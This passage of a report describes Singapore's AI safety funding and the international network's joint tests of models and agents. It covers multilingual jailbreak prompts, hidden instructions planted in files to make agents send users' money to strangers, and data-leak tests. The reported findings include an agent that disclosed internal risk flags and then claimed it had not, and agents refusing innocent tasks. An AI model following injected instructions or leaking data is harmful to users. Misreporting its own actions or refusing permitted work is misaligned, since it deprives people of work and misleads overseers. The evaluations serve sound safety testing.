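Another grant from the same institute has no stated connection to the Consensus. Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $1.95 million to the association for general support and does not mention the Consensus. The notice was published in July 2026, the month the second edition came out, and one of the edition's contributors, Mark Nitzberg, is listed under the association.

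Michael Belinsky of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, also contributed to the 2025 edition. Schmidt Sciences manages a joint call for proposals on the safety of interacting AI agents, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, which offers up to $1 million per project. The subject is among the 2026 edition's priorities, but the funders presumably chose it before that edition appeared in July, since applications closed on 8 August 2026. The call lists earlier work that its ideas draw on, from Marvin Minsky in 1986 to several papers from 2025. The list does not include the Consensus, though it ends with "among many others".

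#### Singapore's own research money

MDDI's press release *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) doesn't refer to the Consensus, although Singapore's government seems the most likely to build a funding programme on it. Teo launched the plan in January 2026 to spend more than S$1 billion on public AI research and talent between 2025 and 2030. The plan will set up research centres, and one of their priority areas, "responsible AI", overlaps with the Consensus.

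Teo mentioned the Consensus at the launch only while describing a conversation with Bengio at Davos, before she explained the plan. According to *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* (2026), she added that Singapore was still "assessing the need for a second edition of the Exchange". Less than a month later, in New Delhi, she confirmed that the Exchange would go ahead and presented the research plan as an additional effort. The two efforts may well support each other, but she did not claim that one had led to the other.

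A smaller Singaporean funding call overlaps with the Consensus in subject but came before it. AI Singapore, a national research programme, offered up to S$1.2 million per project for work on AI governance, with up to S$900,000 for technical experts and S$300,000 for researchers in the social sciences and humanities. The projects were due to start in January 2026, after the 2025 edition, but the timetable in AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance* (2025) dates the call's announcement to 15 April 2025, eleven days before the first Exchange met.

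### Why matching topics prove little

If a funder announced grants for detecting deception in AI models, that would hardly be evidence that the Consensus had influenced the funder. The Consensus is so broad that the grants would match it whether or not anyone there had read it.

The funder may also have drawn directly on the older agendas behind the 2025 edition, which would lead it to many of the same topics. The Alignment Project, a grant programme of the UK AI Security Institute, is an especially clear example. The institute's own agenda was one of the sources for the Consensus, so the project's topics would probably resemble parts of it even if the Singapore meetings had never taken place.

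Singapore passed a law in 2025 that requires online services to remove harmful content once someone notifies them of it. The law predates the 2026 edition, which made image-based abuse one of its policy areas, so that edition can't have prompted it.

In her May 2026 speech, Teo announced a scheme to accredit independent AI testers, but its link to the Consensus is less clear. Both editions call for research that would make outside testing easier, which could have encouraged the scheme. Teo's stated reason, though, was that companies deploying AI ask which testers they can trust. Singapore had also been building up AI testing since at least 2023, when it launched the AI Verify Foundation to develop open-source testing tools.

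Distinctive ideas or wording would be better evidence of influence than a shared topic, but the Consensus borrowed both its "area of mutual interest" and its layered structure. A funder who used either could have found it elsewhere. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on institutes and funders to say what influenced them. Singapore could start by publishing who offered the money and for which projects.

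## Singapore's role in the network of AI safety institutes

Singapore hosts the scientists who write the Consensus and also tests AI models with other governments, mainly through the Network, a group of AI safety institutes and similar public bodies. The Network grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent, an annex to the declaration that government leaders adopted in May 2024, and started work that November. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although researchers from Chinese state-backed institutes help write the Consensus.

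In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes their joint work fairly well, but it drops the word "safety", as the summits had done. The United Kingdom became coordinator at the same time. Singapore holds no such office, but it has led some of the members' joint tests. It also hosts the ISE, which is separate from the Network.

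### Testing safeguards in ten languages

Singapore led the Network's second joint testing exercise, which looked for cases where a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in another language, such as Telugu. Singapore and Japan announced a report on the exercise in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety*. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), gives the full results.

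The institutes started with about 700 English prompts from public datasets, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (wording prompts to get around a model's rules). They translated the prompts into nine other languages, producing more than 6,000 new ones. Singapore's institute then used Moonshot, its own open-source software, to test two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on them. A third model classified each response as acceptable or not, and people at the participating institutes checked its labels. Where the two differed, the human label counted.

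On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The report does not identify which model was which. Rates of acceptable responses in other languages were usually slightly below those in English, within about 10 to 15%. The gap was widest for jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, each model did worse in English than in its best other language.

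The AI judge disagreed with human annotators most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of responses. The rate was 15.0% for Telugu, 10.6% for Mandarin, and 5% or below for four of the ten languages. The most common cause of disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. For example, one user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair, and the model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human annotator did not.

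Small differences between languages mean little here because most results come from a single run and few people checked each language. Canada's institute translated only some of the prompts into Cantonese and wrote them for readers in Hong Kong, but it judged the responses by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. By those standards, some of the prompts were no longer requests for anything harmful.

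*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of African evaluation projects, criticises the division of labour and classes the exercise as "extractive collaboration", though it calls the methods rigorous. Kenya's team annotated the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis, but Singapore ran the models and built the scoring tools, and there is no record that the Kenyans had direct access to the models. The criticism seems fair for this exercise, though the institutes discussed the categories of harm together, and Kenya wrote some of the test tasks for the next exercise.

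### From answers to actions

The third joint exercise tested AI agents because they can carry out fraud, not just describe it. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

In Singapore's part of the testing, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that mistakes harmed nobody. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to handle badly. For example, one asked the agent to post a set of tweets that included a password.

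The stronger agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one passed between 14% and 35%. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or failing to use its tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in that kind of failure.

An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. Hidden instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian annotators concluded that this was because the agents were worse at following them in Farsi. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as the agents get better at the language. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of what the agent can do.

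Two AI judges also scored the agents and did worse than the judge in the language exercise. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient; for instance, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

The cybersecurity part was mostly about method. The British, Australian and EU teams gave two open-weight models sets of hacking puzzles and varied one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test machines affected 13% to 40% of the failed tasks, so the scores may be too low. In the report's detailed analysis, Model E got worse when the testers made its output more random, but the list of key findings attributes this decline to Model F. Agents have improved so much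 since then that the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the lessons about how to run such tests still apply.

#### The test with South Korea

The Singapore and South Korean institutes then studied data leaks more closely. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gave a first account, and *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), gave the full results. This time there was no attacker, and three agents did 12 ordinary jobs, such as handling refunds and welcoming new employees. In one job, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send round a summary of the previous meeting without revealing an internal note about possibly suing that company.

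Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each agent. In Singapore's environment, 16.7% to 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. In South Korea's, the range was 15.0% to 35.0%. Most of the other runs broke only a few of the rules. In one of the odder failures, an agent noted that it must not tell a customer about internal risk flags, told the customer about them, and then reported that it had not.

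On the tasks that Singapore designed, 58.3% of the best agent's runs were perfect in Singapore's environment but only 35.0% were in South Korea's, even though the model, tasks and scoring criteria were the same. If two institutes that planned a test together can get such different results, a regulator should be wary of a pass mark based on one institute's percentage.

The scoring improved considerably. In the sample that people checked, the AI judge agreed with them on 99.3% of criteria for Singapore's set and 95.6% for South Korea's. Baek and colleagues had replaced broad questions with narrow ones, such as whether an email disclosed a software access key. This probably explains much of the improvement, although the models and tasks had also changed.

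### What entered the Network's common documents

In February 2026 the Network published eight points on which its members agree, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are general principles of good testing, for example that evaluators should know why they are running a test and should report it so that others can repeat it. The last is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. The multilingual exercise had found this, but the Network does not credit the point to Singapore or the exercise.

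Singapore's influence is easier to document in the Network's first best practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the members completed for a meeting in Seoul that July. The guide is for independent testers and builds mainly on NIST guidance. It refers readers three times to the "Starter Kit" from Singapore's IMDA for testing AI applications, on questions such as how far to trust an AI judge. It also recommends Singapore's Moonshot software, along with the British institute's Inspect.

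The guide advises testers to check AI judges against human verdicts, which fits the results of the joint exercises. But it leaves out most of what Singapore's tests were about. It doesn't cover AI agents or tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and it gives no advice on testing in several languages, which the members had agreed was important five months earlier. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members' next guidance will emphasize agents.

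The February document also listed questions that members had not agreed on, and three institutes wrote papers in response. Canada's paper discussed what testers should disclose, and France's discussed what to test first when money is short. Singapore wrote *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). A system is the whole product that people use, including the model, data, filters and tools. A model that invents facts might get a historical date wrong in a general chat but invent a refund policy in a customer service system.

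Singapore AISI recommends testing a system under the conditions in which people will use it. Since no universal pass mark exists, testers should name the failures they will not tolerate at all, and compare everything else with an earlier version of the system or with human performance. Fitting tests so closely to each product makes the results hard to compare, which the institute lists as an unsolved problem.

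### Proposals to other governments

In autumn 2026 Singapore's leaders turned from testing AI to proposing international rules. Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that countries should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Such a treaty would set out principles and institutions first and leave the details for later, as the UN's climate convention did. Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) reports that Balakrishnan also suggested an international body to set technical standards, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model. He thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development because of the superpowers' rivalry and the money at stake.

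This was a suggestion and had no draft text. The UN's own talks on AI are due to continue at a conference in May 2027, but The Stack points out that the UN has very little power to enforce rules directly.

That same week, Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the EU in a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that calls for binding government oversight of frontier models. When the signatories met online on 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested that interested countries start a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses that existing rules do not cover. They would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely, and only then consider a wider system.

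Wong modelled his proposed incident-reporting pilot on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The Consensus uses the same comparison in its discussion of incident records. But neither AsiaOne's account of the pilot nor Garekar's account of the UN speech mentions the Consensus. Wong did say that countries should build on existing efforts, which would have been a natural place to mention it.

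### Can a small state bring the powers together?

Singapore is well qualified to host mainly because it is not competing to build the most powerful AI. Wong said in June 2026 that its advantage lies in testing and refining applications, according to The Online Citizen's *Wong positions Singapore as AI application hub as global order fractures* (2026). Because it has no national champion to protect, Singapore can more easily persuade American and Chinese experts that a meeting or a test is not designed to help a competitor. It also has long experience organising countries that have little power individually. *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026) notes that Singapore convenes the UN's Forum of Small States, which has about 108 members. Most of these members will use AI that other countries build.

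The ISE is the best evidence that this works, since it draws researchers from both countries. Both also sent delegates to an international standards meeting in Singapore in April 2026, which considered a proposed standard for testing generative AI (*IDM's Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark*, 2026). Their attendance is weaker evidence, because the committee meets twice a year and its members would probably have attended wherever it was held.

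The Network's joint exercises do not appear to have brought the US and Chinese governments together to test models. China is not a member of the Network. The United States is, but the reports on the multilingual and agent exercises do not list it as a participant. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* gives the number of countries as ten, but the exercise reports list nine participants, including the EU. The US government did contribute indirectly, because the cybersecurity testers used software from its AI testing centre.

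Singapore also depends on developers for access to their models. In the joint tests, the institutes used models they could download or reach through a developer's online service. Wong said in October that what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that make them. Singapore can't force an American or Chinese company to hand over a model before release. It could set conditions for selling AI there, but a market of six million people gives it little leverage.

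Singapore's new proposals may also make hosting harder. The Consensus leaves regulation aside, but Singapore has signed a declaration in favour of binding oversight, and governments that oppose such oversight may be less willing to send their experts.
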